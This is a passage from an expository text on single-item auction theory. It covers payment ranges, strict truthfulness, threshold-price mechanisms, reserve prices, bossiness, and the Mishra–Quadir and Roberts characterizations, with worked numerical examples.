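v (x(v′) − x(v)) ≤ p(v′) − p(v) ≤ v′ (x(v′) − x(v)).

When values are discrete, monotonicity is still necessary and sufficient for an allocation rule to be implementable, but the payment is no longer unique. For two neighbouring values v and v′, the incentive constraints require only that the extra payment per unit of extra winning probability lie between v and v′.

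Pricing every increase in probability at the upper end of its gap gives the largest payments, and pricing it at the lower end gives the smallest. If the only possible values are 2, 6 and 12, with winning probabilities 0, ½ and 1, the range is as follows:

| Report | Winning probability | Smallest payment | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | ½ | 2 × ½ = 1 | 6 × ½ = 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 + 6 × ½ = 4 | 3 + 12 × ½ = 9 |

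The payments of 2 and 7 from the earlier example lie inside the range. They would still make truthful bidding a dominant strategy here, but the seller could charge more.

*A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) calls payments "proper" if the seller cannot raise them for any group of values while keeping the same allocation rule and a mechanism that is truthful and worth joining. Working with BIC, the paper proves that the upper-end payments are proper for every monotone rule, and notes that a revenue-maximising mechanism always has proper payments. Giannakopoulos and Hahn derive the same payments for DSIC mechanisms through linear programming. At the seller's optimum, a bidder is always indifferent between telling the truth and reporting the next value down. With values of 1, 10 and 100, the price is therefore 10.

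The range of possible payments narrows as the gaps between values shrink. The largest and smallest payments for a report differ by the sum, over all the gaps below it, of the gap's width times the rise in winning probability across it. Since the probability rises by at most 1 in total, the difference cannot exceed the widest gap. If the possible values are one cent apart, the allocation rule determines every payment to within a cent.

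A bidder's possible values can also form continuous intervals with a gap between them. If the values run from 0 to 4 and from 10 to 20, and only bidders in the upper interval win, any price from 4 to 10 is truthful. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds on u, the gain from truthful bidding, once u is known at one value. Payments are unique when the two bounds coincide. In the example, the bounds differ because the slope of u must change from 0 to 1 somewhere in the gap, and the allocation rule doesn't determine where, since no bidder has a value there.

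### Strict truthfulness

Under DSIC, a lie may do exactly as well as the truth, as many lies do in the second-price auction. This allows equilibria that the seller does not want. Escudé and Sinander give the example of a second-price auction in which one bidder always bids above every possible value and all the others bid zero. The high bidder wins for free, and the others would have to overpay to win, so nobody has a reason to change their bid, even if one of the losers values the item most.

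A mechanism is strictly DSIC if every lie lowers the bidder's payoff, whatever the rivals report. Truth is then each bidder's only dominant strategy, and the equilibrium with the overbidder disappears. Escudé and Sinander prove that a direct mechanism is strictly DSIC if and only if x is strictly increasing and the payment formula holds. This is because a bidder with value v who reports w loses ∫_w^v [x(z) − x(w)] dz, which is zero exactly when x is flat between w and v. In the example with a half chance, a bidder with value 8 loses nothing by reporting 5. When values fill a range, no deterministic mechanism is strictly DSIC, because its winning probability is always 0 or 1 and so must be flat somewhere.

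However, a small change makes any DSIC mechanism strict. Escudé and Sinander scale values to lie between 0 and 1. With a small probability δ, the seller replaces the original rule with a lottery in which bidder i wins with probability (v_i + 1) divided by the sum of (v_j + 1) over all bidders. A higher report now always raises the bidder's chance of winning, and payments follow the formula. As δ approaches 0, every winning probability and payment approaches its original value.

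Consider a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are 0.8 and 0.5, and let δ be 1%. In the lottery, bidder 1 wins with probability 1.8/3.3, or about 55%, and pays about 0.05. The change lowers bidder 1's expected payment from 0.5 to about 0.4955. The seller gives up little, but the added incentive to report truthfully is also tiny. If a value of 1 means 1,000 dollars, bidder 1 would lose about 0.7 cents by reporting 700 dollars instead of 800. That loss is enough to rule out the lie in theory, though a real bidder might not notice it.

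The revelation principle does not hold for strict truthfulness. Suppose the seller keeps the item, charges nothing and allows each bidder only one action. That action is trivially strictly dominant, since there is no alternative. The equivalent direct mechanism asks bidders for their values and ignores them, so they do equally well whether or not they report truthfully.

### Why one number per bidder is enough

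Monotonicity is a condition on pairs of reports, yet it is enough to ensure that some payment rule deters all lies at once. This is because a bidder's private information is a single number. In general, payments that deter lying within each pair of reports may not combine into a single payment rule.

*Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which they do not. The example has three outcomes, which can stand for zero, one or two units of a good, and one buyer with three possible types. The seller wants each type to get the quantity in the last column.

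| Type | Worth of one unit | Worth of two units | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 70 | none |
| B | 60 | 85 | one |
| C | 40 | 75 | two |

For any two of the types, some prices make both report honestly. Types A and B are honest if one unit costs between 55 and 60, types B and C if the second unit adds between 25 and 35 to the price, and types A and C if two units cost between 70 and 75. No prices work for all three types, because one unit must cost at least 55 and the second must add at least 25, so two units cost at least 80. Type C values two units at 75 and would claim to be type A.

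This example satisfies the pairwise condition called weak monotonicity. If a change of type moves the outcome from a to b, the new type's extra value for b over a must be at least as large as the old type's. For a single item and deterministic rules, this reduces to ordinary monotonicity.

A stronger condition, cyclic monotonicity, applies to every finite loop of types in which each type considers imitating the next. Truthfulness requires that the value a type gets from its own outcome, minus the value it would get from the next type's outcome, be at least its own payment minus the next type's. The payments cancel around the loop, so the value differences must add up to zero or more. In the example, A imitating B contributes 0 − 55, B imitating C contributes 60 − 85, and C imitating A contributes 75 − 0, for a total of −5, which violates the condition. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that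 an allocation rule is implementable if and only if it is cyclically monotone, as Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues recount in *Monotonicity and Implementability*.

When each bidder's type is a single number, ordinary monotonicity implies the condition on loops. For the bidder with possible values 2, 6 and 12 and winning probabilities 0, ½ and 1, multiplying each value by its own probability and adding gives 0 + 3 + 12 = 15. If each value instead takes the probability of the next one in the loop, the total is 1 + 6 + 0 = 7. Matching the highest values with the highest probabilities always gives the largest total, so no loop can produce a negative sum. Types A, B and C cannot be ranked this way, because B values one unit most but C gains most from the second.

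Pairwise checks can also suffice for richer types, if there are enough types. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that weak monotonicity is sufficient for deterministic rules when the buyer can have any list of values, subject only to restrictions such as more units never being worth less. Michael Saks and Lan Yu extended the result to every convex set of types, provided there are finitely many outcomes. Adding types makes weak monotonicity more demanding because there are more pairs to check. If the buyer in the example could also be any mixture of types A, B and C, no extension of the seller's plan to the new types would satisfy weak monotonicity.

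Ashlagi and colleagues show that convexity is close to necessary when types have two or more dimensions. If a set of types is not convex even after its boundary points are added, some monotone rule on it with finitely many outcomes has no truthful payments. That rule may have to use lotteries and sometimes select no outcome. In one dimension, every monotone rule is implementable whatever the shape of the set, even if the only possible values are 1, 10 and 100.

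A bidder in a single-item sale can also have more than one private number. For example, a bidder may have one value for winning the item and another for the harm suffered if a particular rival gets it. Even if the allocation rule is monotone in each number separately, there may be no payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

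## Deterministic mechanisms as threshold prices

In a deterministic mechanism, every winning probability is 0 or 1. With the rivals' reports v_-i fixed, bidder i's winning probability x_i never falls as i's report rises from zero, so it can change at most once, from 0 to 1. The report at which it changes is bidder i's threshold price, t_i(v_-i). The threshold is zero if every report wins and infinite if none does.

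The payment formula then gives the price. Suppose p_i(0, v_-i) = 0. The graph of x_i has height 0 up to the threshold and height 1 after it, so the area under it up to a winning report v_i is v_i − t_i(v_-i). The winner pays

v_i − (v_i − t_i(v_-i)) = t_i(v_-i),

and a loser pays nothing. Each bidder therefore faces a take-it-or-leave-it price that can depend on the rivals' reports but not on their own. The converse holds too: if t_i is any function of v_-i, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, by the same argument as for the second-price auction.

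Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues prove the same result without the formula in *Competitive Auctions*. Suppose bidder i pays 6 after one winning report and 8 after another, with the rival reports unchanged. A bidder whose true value is the second report would then make the first one. All winning reports must therefore lead to the same price, t. A bidder with a value above t must win, since otherwise they would do better by making a winning report. A bidder with a value below t must lose, since otherwise they would do better by staying away. The proof also covers sets of possible values with gaps, where t need not equal the lowest winning value.

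If losers pay or receive something, a bidder's threshold is their payment on winning minus their payment on losing, as Hartline notes. In the second-price auction with rebates, bidder 1 faced rival reports of 7 and 3, paid 6 on winning and received 1 on losing. The difference is 6 − (−1) = 7, the same threshold as without rebates. From here on, losers pay nothing.

Goldberg and colleagues call an auction of this kind bid-independent. For each bidder, the auctioneer applies some function f to the other bids and offers that bidder the item at the resulting price. If f picks the highest of the other bids, the result is the second-price auction. Other authors call the price a critical bid, as in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*. Beyhaghi, Golrezaei and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Approximations for Posted Price Mechanisms, Second Price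 Auctions and Free-Order Prophets*, use the name "taxation principle" and credit it to Peter Hammond's 1979 work.

### Keeping two bidders from winning at once

Goldberg and colleagues studied goods such as audio files, which the seller can copy without limit. Any collection of price functions then gives a valid sale, because serving one bidder never prevents the seller from serving another. One of their auctions offers each bidder the single price that would earn the most from the other bidders. Suppose the bids are 10, 9 and 8. The bidder who bid 10 faces a price of 8, since selling to both of the others at 8 earns 16 and selling to one of them at 9 earns only 9. The bidder who bid 9 also faces a price of 8. The bidder who bid 8 faces a price of 9 and declines. Two bidders win, which is fine for audio files but impossible for a painting. (The lookahead auction avoids this conflict by making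 an offer only to the highest bidder, at a price no lower than the second-highest bid.)

Because there is only one item, the price functions must be chosen so that at most one bidder's value exceeds their threshold at any profile. This is the only constraint linking the bidders, so each t_i can otherwise be any function of the rivals' reports.

Take two bidders and let t_1 = v_2/2 and t_2 = v_1/2, so each bidder's price is half the other's report. Neither offer, on its own, gives its bidder a reason to misreport. But at the profile (4, 4), both prices are 2 and both bidders accept, though there is only one item. This happens whenever neither value is more than twice the other.

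If a coin toss picks one of the two winners, who then pays their own price, a bidder can still gain by misreporting. At (4, 4), bidder 1 would win half the time at a price of 2, for an expected gain of 1. If bidder 1 reports 9 instead, their own price stays at 2, but bidder 2's price rises to 4.5, so bidder 2 declines and bidder 1 wins for certain, gaining 2. A coin toss did work with the fixed price of 2 in the earlier example, because neither bidder's report could change the other's price.

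Doubling the rival's report instead of halving it gives t_1 = 2v_2 and t_2 = 2v_1. These functions are compatible because if both bidders won, v_1 would exceed 2v_2 and v_2 would exceed 2v_1, so v_1 would exceed 4v_1, which is impossible. But at (6, 4), bidder 1 faces a price of 8 and bidder 2 a price of 12, so the item goes unsold. If the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between zero and a common maximum, this happens half the time.

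A seller can always make incompatible prices compatible by raising some of them, and with two bidders it is enough to raise one bidder's prices. If the seller keeps t_1 = v_2/2, bidder 1 wins whenever v_2 is below 2v_1, so bidder 2's price must be at least 2v_1. Setting t_2 = 2v_1 sells the item at every profile except ties, where v_2 = 2v_1. In general, t_2(v_1) must be at least as high as every report of bidder 2 against which bidder 1 would win by reporting v_1. With more bidders, the seller can take them in turn and raise each one's price until it conflicts with none of those already settled. This is always possible because a bidder facing an infinite price never wins.

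Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, use this kind of repair in auctions of several items. They train a neural network to produce a menu for each bidder, a list of bundles and prices computed from the other bidders' bids alone. Each bidder receives the entry that is best for them according to their bid. For one item without lotteries, the menu has two entries, no item at price zero and the item at price t_i. The trained menus sometimes allocate the same item twice. Wang and colleagues explain that scaling down the allocations would destroy truthfulness, because a bidder's report would then affect their own menu through the other bidder's choice. They instead change the prices as little as possible until the bidders' choices are always compatible.

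### Ties

A bidder whose value equals the threshold gains zero whether they win or lose, so truthfulness allows either outcome. When copies are unlimited, the seller can settle each bidder's ties separately, but with one item the tie rules must never let two bidders win. In a second-price auction where both bidders report 4, both are at their thresholds and only one can win. Hartline's simplest rule favours bidder 1, who wins with any report of at least v_2, while bidder 2 needs a report strictly above v_1. He usually prefers a coin toss because it treats the bidders alike, though the mechanism is then no longer strictly deterministic.

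Beyhaghi and colleagues identify two cases in which ties need no special treatment. If values are independent and drawn from continuous distributions, a bidder's value equals their threshold with probability zero. If there are finitely many possible values, the designer can set the thresholds so that at most one bidder ever meets theirs, and that bidder wins. For example, suppose the possible values are 1, 2 and 3 and bidder 1 wins ties. Bidder 1's threshold is v_2, and bidder 2's is the next value above v_1, or infinity if v_1 is 3. At (2, 2), bidder 1 meets a threshold of 2 and bidder 2 falls short of a threshold of 3.

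### The two-bidder picture

A mechanism for two bidders can be drawn in the plane, where each profile is a point with v_1 on the horizontal axis and v_2 on the vertical axis. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Papadimitriou and Pierrakos, 2010) divides the points into a region A where bidder 1 wins, a region B where bidder 2 wins and a region C where the seller keeps the item.

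By monotonicity, moving right from a point in A never leaves A, because this raises bidder 1's report and leaves bidder 2's unchanged. Likewise, moving up from a point in B never leaves B. The left edge of A is the graph of t_1, and the lower edge of B is the graph of t_2. At a point in A, bidder 1 therefore pays the horizontal position of A's left edge at that height. At a point in B, bidder 2 pays the height of B's lower edge directly below the point.

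Compatibility means that the two regions do not overlap, which Papadimitriou and Pierrakos express as a non-crossing condition on the two edges. The edges may touch, but neither may pass into the other bidder's region. Both test rules use the same two lines through the origin, v_2 = 2v_1 and v_2 = v_1/2. When each bidder pays half the other's report, A is everything to the right of the steep line and B is everything above the shallow one, so the regions overlap in the wedge between the lines. When each pays double the other's report, A is below the shallow line and B is above the steep one, so the item goes unsold in the wedge.

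The shapes also rule out certain pairs of wins at different profiles. If bidder 1 wins at (3, 4), then bidder 2 cannot win at (4, 3), or at any other point below and to the right of (3, 4). If bidder 2 did win at (4, 3), both bidders would win the item at (4, 4), because bidder 1's winning region extends to the right from (3, 4) and bidder 2's extends upward from (4, 3).

The edges need not slope upwards. Suppose bidder 1's price is 5 if bidder 2 reports 3 or less, and 2 if bidder 2 reports more than 3. Bidder 1 still has no reason to misreport, even though a higher report from bidder 2 lowers the price. But the seller loses sales. When v_1 is above 2, bidder 1 wins whenever bidder 2 reports more than 3, so bidder 2 cannot be allowed to win at any report. At (4, 1), bidder 1 declines the price of 5, bidder 2 has no offer, and the item goes unsold.

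With two bidders, the price bidder 1 faces can fall as bidder 2's report rises only if the item sometimes goes unsold. Suppose bidder 1 has a fixed value, loses when bidder 2 reports 1 and wins when bidder 2 reports 6. If the item were always sold, bidder 2 would win with a report of 1 and lose with a report of 6, which breaks monotonicity.

### Familiar auctions in the picture

In the second-price auction, t_1 = v_2 and t_2 = v_1. Both edges lie on the diagonal. Bidder 1 wins below it, bidder 2 wins above it, and there is no unsold region.

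A reserve price is a minimum price set in advance, and a seller who knows something about the bidders may set a different one for each. Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, distinguish two ways to apply these reserves. With lazy reserves, the seller finds the highest bidder and sells only if the bid meets that bidder's reserve. The price is the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. With eager reserves, the seller discards every bid below its bidder's reserve, then runs a second-price auction among the rest. The winner pays the larger of their reserve and the second-highest remaining bid. According to Beyhaghi and colleagues, ad exchanges run the eager version several billion times a day.

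Second-price auctions with lazy and eager reserves are both threshold mechanisms. Bidder i's lazy threshold is the larger of their reserve and the highest rival bid. Their eager threshold is the larger of their reserve and the highest rival bid that meets its own reserve. Ignoring some rival bids cannot raise the maximum, so eager thresholds never exceed lazy ones. Any bidder who wins under lazy reserves therefore also wins under eager reserves, at the same price or a lower one, and the item sometimes sells under eager reserves when it would not under lazy ones.

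Either the lazy or the eager auction can raise more revenue. In an example by Paes Leme and colleagues, three bidders bid 7, 5 and 3. With reserves of 8, 1 and 2, the lazy auction does not sell the item because the highest bid is below that bidder's reserve of 8, while the eager auction discards that bid and sells to the second bidder for 3. With reserves of 2, 6 and 1, the first bidder wins both auctions but pays 5 in the lazy one and 3 in the eager one, which discards the bid of 5 because it is below that bidder's reserve of 6.

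Under sequential posted prices, the seller offers each bidder a fixed price in turn and stops when one accepts. The first bidder's threshold is a constant. The second bidder's threshold is their own posted price if the first bidder declines and infinite if the first accepts. Beyhaghi and colleagues have the seller approach the bidders in decreasing order of price, but truthfulness does not depend on the order.

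The table compares these rules for two bidders, with a price or reserve of 2 for bidder 1 and 6 for bidder 2.

| Mechanism | t_1 | t_2 | Outcome at (3, 5) | Outcome at (8, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | v_2 | v_1 | bidder 2 pays 3 | bidder 1 pays 7 |
| Lazy reserves | larger of 2 and v_2 | larger of 6 and v_1 | unsold | bidder 1 pays 7 |
| Eager reserves | 2 if v_2 is below 6, otherwise v_2 | larger of 6 and v_1 | bidder 1 pays 2 | bidder 1 pays 7 |
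| Posted prices, bidder 2 first | 2 if v_2 is below 6, otherwise infinite | 6 | bidder 1 pays 2 | bidder 2 pays 6 |

Eager reserves and posted prices both leave the item unsold when v_1 is below 2 and v_2 is below 6. Lazy reserves also leave it unsold when (v_1, v_2) is in the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 6), where bidder 2 bids more than bidder 1 but less than the reserve.

Eager reserves and posted prices differ only in the upper right corner, where both values meet their reserves. Posted prices give the whole corner to whichever bidder the seller approaches first, while eager reserves split it along the diagonal. In this corner, the eager winner pays at least the rival's bid, which is at least the rival's reserve, so the price is never below 6. A posted price brings in at most 6. Elsewhere the two rules collect the same amount, so eager reserves never earn less than posted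 prices at the same levels. Beyhaghi and colleagues credit this result to Chawla and co-authors.

In another of their examples, bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's between 0 and 2, and the thresholds are t_1 = max(0.5, v_2 − 0.5) and t_2 = max(1, v_1 + 0.5). The item goes unsold when v_1 is below 0.5 and v_2 is below 1. Outside that rectangle, the line v_2 = v_1 + 0.5 separates the values at which bidder 1 wins from those at which bidder 2 wins. At (0.8, 1.2), bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7 despite having the lower value. This amounts to adding 0.5 to bidder 1's report before ranking the two bidders, a simple case of ranking by scores.

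With three or more bidders, the plane becomes a space of higher dimension and prices can depend on rivals in odder ways. Liu and colleagues give a rule in which no bidder's report affects that bidder's own chances. In a version of it with a single cutoff of 5,

- bidder 1 gets the item free if v_2 is at most 5 and v_3 is above 5;
- bidder 2 gets it free if v_3 is at most 5 and v_1 is above 5;
- bidder 3 gets it free if v_1 is at most 5 and v_2 is above 5.

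Every threshold is either zero or infinite. Two bidders can never both win, because their winning conditions would require one report to be both above and below 5. With values of 10, 7 and 3, bidder 2 gets the item. If all three values are on the same side of 5, nobody gets it.

### Counting the deterministic members

When each bidder has finitely many possible values, we can count the deterministic allocation rules in the class, though each rule may allow a range of prices because there are gaps between the values. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2. There are four value profiles and three possible outcomes at each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules, of which 30 are monotone.

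Finding them starts with choosing bidder 1's thresholds. For each report by bidder 2, bidder 1's threshold can be 1 (always wins), 2 (wins only by reporting 2) or infinite (never wins). Bidder 2 has two possible reports, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 choices.

Then count the thresholds left for bidder 2, separately for each report of bidder 1:

- If bidder 1 wins against a report of 2, bidder 2 can never win, which leaves one option.
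- If bidder 1 wins against a report of 1 but not 2, bidder 2 can win with a report of 2 or never, which leaves two options.
- If bidder 1 loses against both reports, bidder 2 has all three options.

Bidder 2's threshold against one report of bidder 1 does not restrict their threshold against the other, so the numbers of options for the two thresholds multiply. Suppose bidder 1's threshold is 1 against a report of 1 and 2 against a report of 2, as in a second-price auction where bidder 1 wins ties. If bidder 1 reports 2, they win against both reports, which leaves bidder 2 one option. If bidder 1 reports 1, they win only against a report of 1, which leaves bidder 2 two options. The product is 2, because at the profile (1, 2) the item can either go to bidder 2 or stay unsold. The table gives this product for all nine choices of bidder 1's thresholds.

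| Bidder 1's threshold when bidder 2 reports 2 | Threshold 1 when bidder 2 reports 1 | Threshold 2 when bidder 2 reports 1 | Infinite threshold when bidder 2 reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Infinite | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The rows add up to 3, 8 and 19, for a total of 30.

The same method works for larger cases. When each bidder has three possible values, bidder 1 has four possible thresholds against each of bidder 2's three reports, which gives 64 choices, and 594 of the 19,683 rules qualify. Liu and colleagues give one of the rejected rules, for buyers with values of 1, 10 and 100. When the other buyer reports 1, buyer 1 wins with a value of 1, loses with 10 and wins again with 100. The rule is therefore not dominant-strategy incentive compatible, although it is Bayesian incentive compatible.

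The next table shows the effects of the two constraints separately. The second column gives the number of rules that are feasible but may not be truthful. The third gives the number of pairs of threshold functions, one for each bidder, that are truthful but may sell the item to both bidders. Mechanisms in the class are both feasible and truthful.

| Values per bidder | Feasible rules | Pairs of threshold functions | Members of the class |
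|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 81 | 30 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 4,096 | 594 |
| 4 | 43,046,721 | 390,625 | 19,246 |

The members make up 37% of the feasible rules with two values each, 3% with three and about 0.04% with four.

Few mechanisms in the class sell the item at every profile. With two bidders who each have two possible values, only 6 of the 30 do. Two of these always give the item to the same bidder, and two are second-price auctions that break ties in favour of one bidder or the other. In the remaining two, the seller offers the item to one bidder at a price of 2 and, if that bidder declines, gives it to the other at a price no higher than 1.

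## Deterministic mechanisms that rank bidders by scores

Many deterministic mechanisms can be described much more briefly by scores than by a list of threshold functions. The seller scores each bidder i with a function U_i, which depends only on that bidder's reported value and never falls as the value rises. The seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest score and keeps it if every score is negative. Ties aside, bidder i's threshold is the value above which their score exceeds zero and every rival's score. This threshold depends only on the rivals' reports, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

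Several mechanisms from the previous section have this form:

| Mechanism | Score of bidder 1 | Score of bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with a reserve of 3 | v_1 − 3 | v_2 − 3 |
| Thresholds max(0.5, v_2 − 0.5) and max(1, v_1 + 0.5) | v_1 − 0.5 | v_2 − 1 |
| Eager reserves of 2 and 6 | v_1 if at least 2, otherwise −1 | v_2 if at least 6, otherwise −1 |
| Posted prices of 2 and 6, bidder 2 first | 1 if v_1 is at least 2, otherwise −1 | 2 if v_2 is at least 6, otherwise −1 |

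### The lookahead auction and bossiness

The lookahead auction, which Amir Ronen introduced in 2001, belongs to the class but has no such scores. *Lookahead Auctions with Pooling* (Feldman, Gravin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an ascending auction with one more step. The price rises until a single bidder remains. The seller then makes that bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer, at a price no lower than the one at which the last rival left. The offer can depend on the losers' reports, which is useful when they carry information about the remaining bidder's value. If the bidder declines, the seller keeps the item.

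The final price is the remaining bidder's threshold, which does not depend on their own report. As in the second-price auction, a bidder whose value is below their threshold could win only by paying more than the item is worth to them.

Suppose there are two bidders, and the seller offers the higher bidder a price of 10 if the lower reported value is 4 and a price of 6 if it is 5. Bidder 1 values the item at 8. If bidder 2 reports 4, bidder 1 declines the price of 10 and the item goes unsold. If bidder 2 reports 5, bidder 1 buys at 6. Bidder 2 loses in both cases, but their report determines whether bidder 1 wins.

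No scores can produce this pattern. Bidder 1 wins when bidder 2 reports 5, so bidder 1 with a value of 8 must outrank both the seller and bidder 2 with a value of 5. Bidder 1 must then also outrank bidder 2 with a value of 4, and so would have to win in that case too.

Economists call such a rule bossy. Mishra and Quadir (2014), in *Non-bossy single object auctions*, define an allocation rule as non-bossy if a bidder who changes their report without changing whether they win never changes anyone else's allocation. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced the term in a 1981 article on dividing goods without payments. In their example, an arbitrary feature of one person's preferences decides which of two others gets everything, and this "boss" never gets anything.

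Two rules from the previous section are also bossy. Under lazy reserves of 2 and 6, the item goes unsold at (3, 5), but bidder 1 wins it at (3, 1), although bidder 2 loses both times. When each bidder's price is double the other's report, bidder 2 wins at (1, 4), but the item goes unsold at (6, 4), although bidder 1 loses both times. This doubling rule gives the item to bidder 1 if v_1 − 2v_2 is positive and to bidder 2 if v_2 − 2v_1 is positive. Neither expression is a score, because each depends on the other bidder's value.

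A score rule is non-bossy, meaning that a loser cannot change the winner while still losing, if the seller breaks ties consistently. A loser who changes their report and still loses leaves the winner's score the highest. In an example by Mishra and Quadir, the seller breaks ties inconsistently, giving the item to bidder 1 when the values are 10, 10 and 8, and to bidder 2 when they are 10, 10 and 9. The item goes to a highest bidder both times, but bidder 3 changes the winner without winning.

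### The theorem of Mishra and Quadir

Mishra and Quadir prove that non-bossiness is also sufficient for the rule to follow a single ranking. At any profile, the seller either keeps the item or gives it to one of the n bidders, so there are n + 1 possible outcomes. Mishra and Quadir write each outcome as a list of the value each bidder gets. With three bidders, giving the item to bidder 2 when v_2 is 7 is written (0, 7, 0), and keeping it is written (0, 0, 0).

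An allocation rule is strongly rationalisable if there is one strict ranking of all such lists, covering every bidder and every possible value, with two properties:

- a higher value for the same bidder always ranks higher;
- at every profile, the rule picks the highest-ranked of the n + 1 lists available there.

By their theorem, the strongly rationalisable rules are exactly the deterministic allocation rules that are monotone and non-bossy, whatever the sets of possible values.

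A rule that gives the item to the bidder with the highest-ranked list is monotone and non-bossy. If the winner's value rises, their list still ranks highest, so they still win. If a loser changes their report and still loses, the highest-ranked list is the same as before, so the winner doesn't change.

The proof of the other direction has to construct the ranking from the rule itself. Bidder i with value x is said to beat bidder j with value y if i wins at some profile in which they have these values. The seller counts as a further participant who wins when the item goes unsold. The proof then has three steps.

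1. The comparison never contradicts itself. Start from a profile where i wins with x against j's y, and change the other bidders' reports one at a time. By non-bossiness, each change either leaves the winner in place or makes the bidder who changed their report the winner. Bidder j's report never changes, so j never becomes the winner.
2. The comparison is transitive. Suppose i with x beats j with y, and j with y beats k with z. Take a profile where i wins against j's y and change k's report to z. The winner is now i or k. It cannot be k, because k with z never wins when j reports y. So i with x beats k with z.
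3. Some pairs of lists may never meet in a way that settles their order. A standard theorem of order theory makes it possible to complete the ranking without reversing any comparison already made. At every profile, the winner beats everyone else present, so the rule always picks the highest-ranked list.

Non-bossiness is a severe restriction. Suppose two bidders each have k possible values. Choosing a non-bossy rule that always sells the item amounts to merging two ordered lists of k values into one, which can be done in 6 ways for k = 2, 20 for k = 3 and 70 for k = 4. For every k, the number of non-bossy rules that sometimes leave the item unsold is one less than the number that always sell it. The non-bossy rules therefore total 11, 39 and 139, compared with 30, 594 and 19,246 for the whole class of deterministic allocation rules.

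### From a ranking to scores

With finitely many possible values, the seller can number the lists from the bottom of the ranking to the top and use the numbers as scores. When values fill an interval, some rankings cannot be represented by scores alone. One example is a second-price auction in which bidder 1 wins ties. To reproduce it without a separate tie-breaking rule, the scores would have to satisfy U_1(x) > U_2(x) for every x, and U_2(y) > U_1(x) whenever y > x. The intervals from U_2(x) to U_1(x) would then be disjoint, and each would contain a rational number. This is impossible because an interval contains more values x than there are rational numbers.

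Mishra and Quadir's second theorem therefore concerns rules that combine scores with a fixed ranking to settle ties, which they call simple utility maximisers with order-based tie-breaking. The theorem assumes that each bidder's possible values run from zero up to some limit, which may be infinite, and that the rule satisfies a continuity condition. The condition requires that, for any two bidders i and j, with the other reports fixed, and any rise ε in i's value, there is some rise δ in j's value such that whenever i wins, i still wins after both rises. Among the rules that satisfy this condition, the monotone and non-bossy ones are exactly the simple utility maximisers with order-based tie-breaking.

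The definition requires only that a bidder's score never fall as their value rises. Read literally, this would allow every score to be zero, so that the tie-breaking ranking alone determined the outcome. The scores constructed in the proof, however, are strictly increasing.

Some familiar rules have scores but violate the continuity condition. When a seller uses posted prices and offers the item to bidder 2 first, at a price of 6, bidder 1 can win with a value of 3 if bidder 2's value is just below 6. However small δ is, bidder 2's value can be close enough to 6 that raising it by δ takes the item away from bidder 1.

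Strictly increasing scores exist even without the condition. One construction pairs every bidder with every rational value, arranges these pairs in a sequence, and gives the k-th pair a weight of 1/2^k. The score of bidder i at value x is the total weight of the pairs ranked below bidder i at x. A higher-ranked pair never gets a lower score, and two different values of the same bidder always get different scores, because a rational number lies between them. Subtracting the seller's total from every score sets the score for keeping the item to zero. The original ranking breaks the ties.

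In *Frugal Path Mechanisms*, Archer and Tardos (2002) had already studied a related class, which they called min function mechanisms. In their setting, a buyer needs a route through a network whose links belong to different owners. According to Mishra and Quadir, Archer and Tardos's result applies to the sale of a single item only if the seller always sells, which rules out reserve prices, and it requires three conditions besides non-bossiness.

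### Roberts's theorem and straight-line scores

Mishra and Quadir present their results as extensions of a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. Roberts considered a group choosing one of finitely many outcomes, where each member i has a value v_i(a) for every outcome a. An affine maximiser gives each member a weight w_i of at least zero, not all of them zero, gives each outcome a constant κ(a), and chooses the outcome with the largest

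w_1 v_1(a) + … + w_n v_n(a) + κ(a).

Payments can make such a rule truthful. In Nath's lecture slides, *CS 6001*, each member with a positive weight w_i pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus 1/w_i times the rest of the sum (the others' weighted values plus the constant). The member's gain is then the whole sum divided by w_i, minus an amount they cannot influence, so they want the rule to maximise the sum at their true values. A member with zero weight pays nothing and must have no influence on the choice, even in ties.

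Roberts proved that no other rules are truthful if there are at least three outcomes, each outcome occurs at some profile, and members may have any values for the outcomes.

For a single item, an affine maximiser gives the outcome "bidder i wins" a score of w_i v_i plus a constant. It is therefore a score rule in which each bidder's score is a linear function of their value, as in the first two rows of the table.

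Single-item sales allow other score rules because a bidder has a positive value only for winning and a value of zero for every other outcome, which leaves fewer false reports for a mechanism to deter. For example, if U_1 = v_1² − 1 and U_2 = v_2 − 1, values of 3 and 4 give scores of 8 and 3, so bidder 1 wins and pays 2, the value at which their score would be 3. This rule is truthful, but the boundary between the two winning regions is the curve v_2 = v_1², which no weights and constants can reproduce. If bidders could attach any value to any of the three outcomes, including a rival's win, Roberts's theorem implies that no truthful rule would make these choices.

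Roberts did not need to assume non-bossiness, but in a single-item sale Mishra and Quadir need it to obtain a ranking, because truthfulness alone allows the lookahead auction.

### What non-bossiness is worth

The usual argument for the condition is that it hinders collusion. *Characterization of Vickrey auction with reserve price for multiple objects* (Basu and Mukherjee, 2018) describes it as a barrier to groups that misreport so that one member benefits and no other member loses. In the lookahead example, bidder 2, whose value is 4, can report 5 without losing anything. Bidder 1 then buys an item worth 8 for 6 and could share the gain of 2 with bidder 2.

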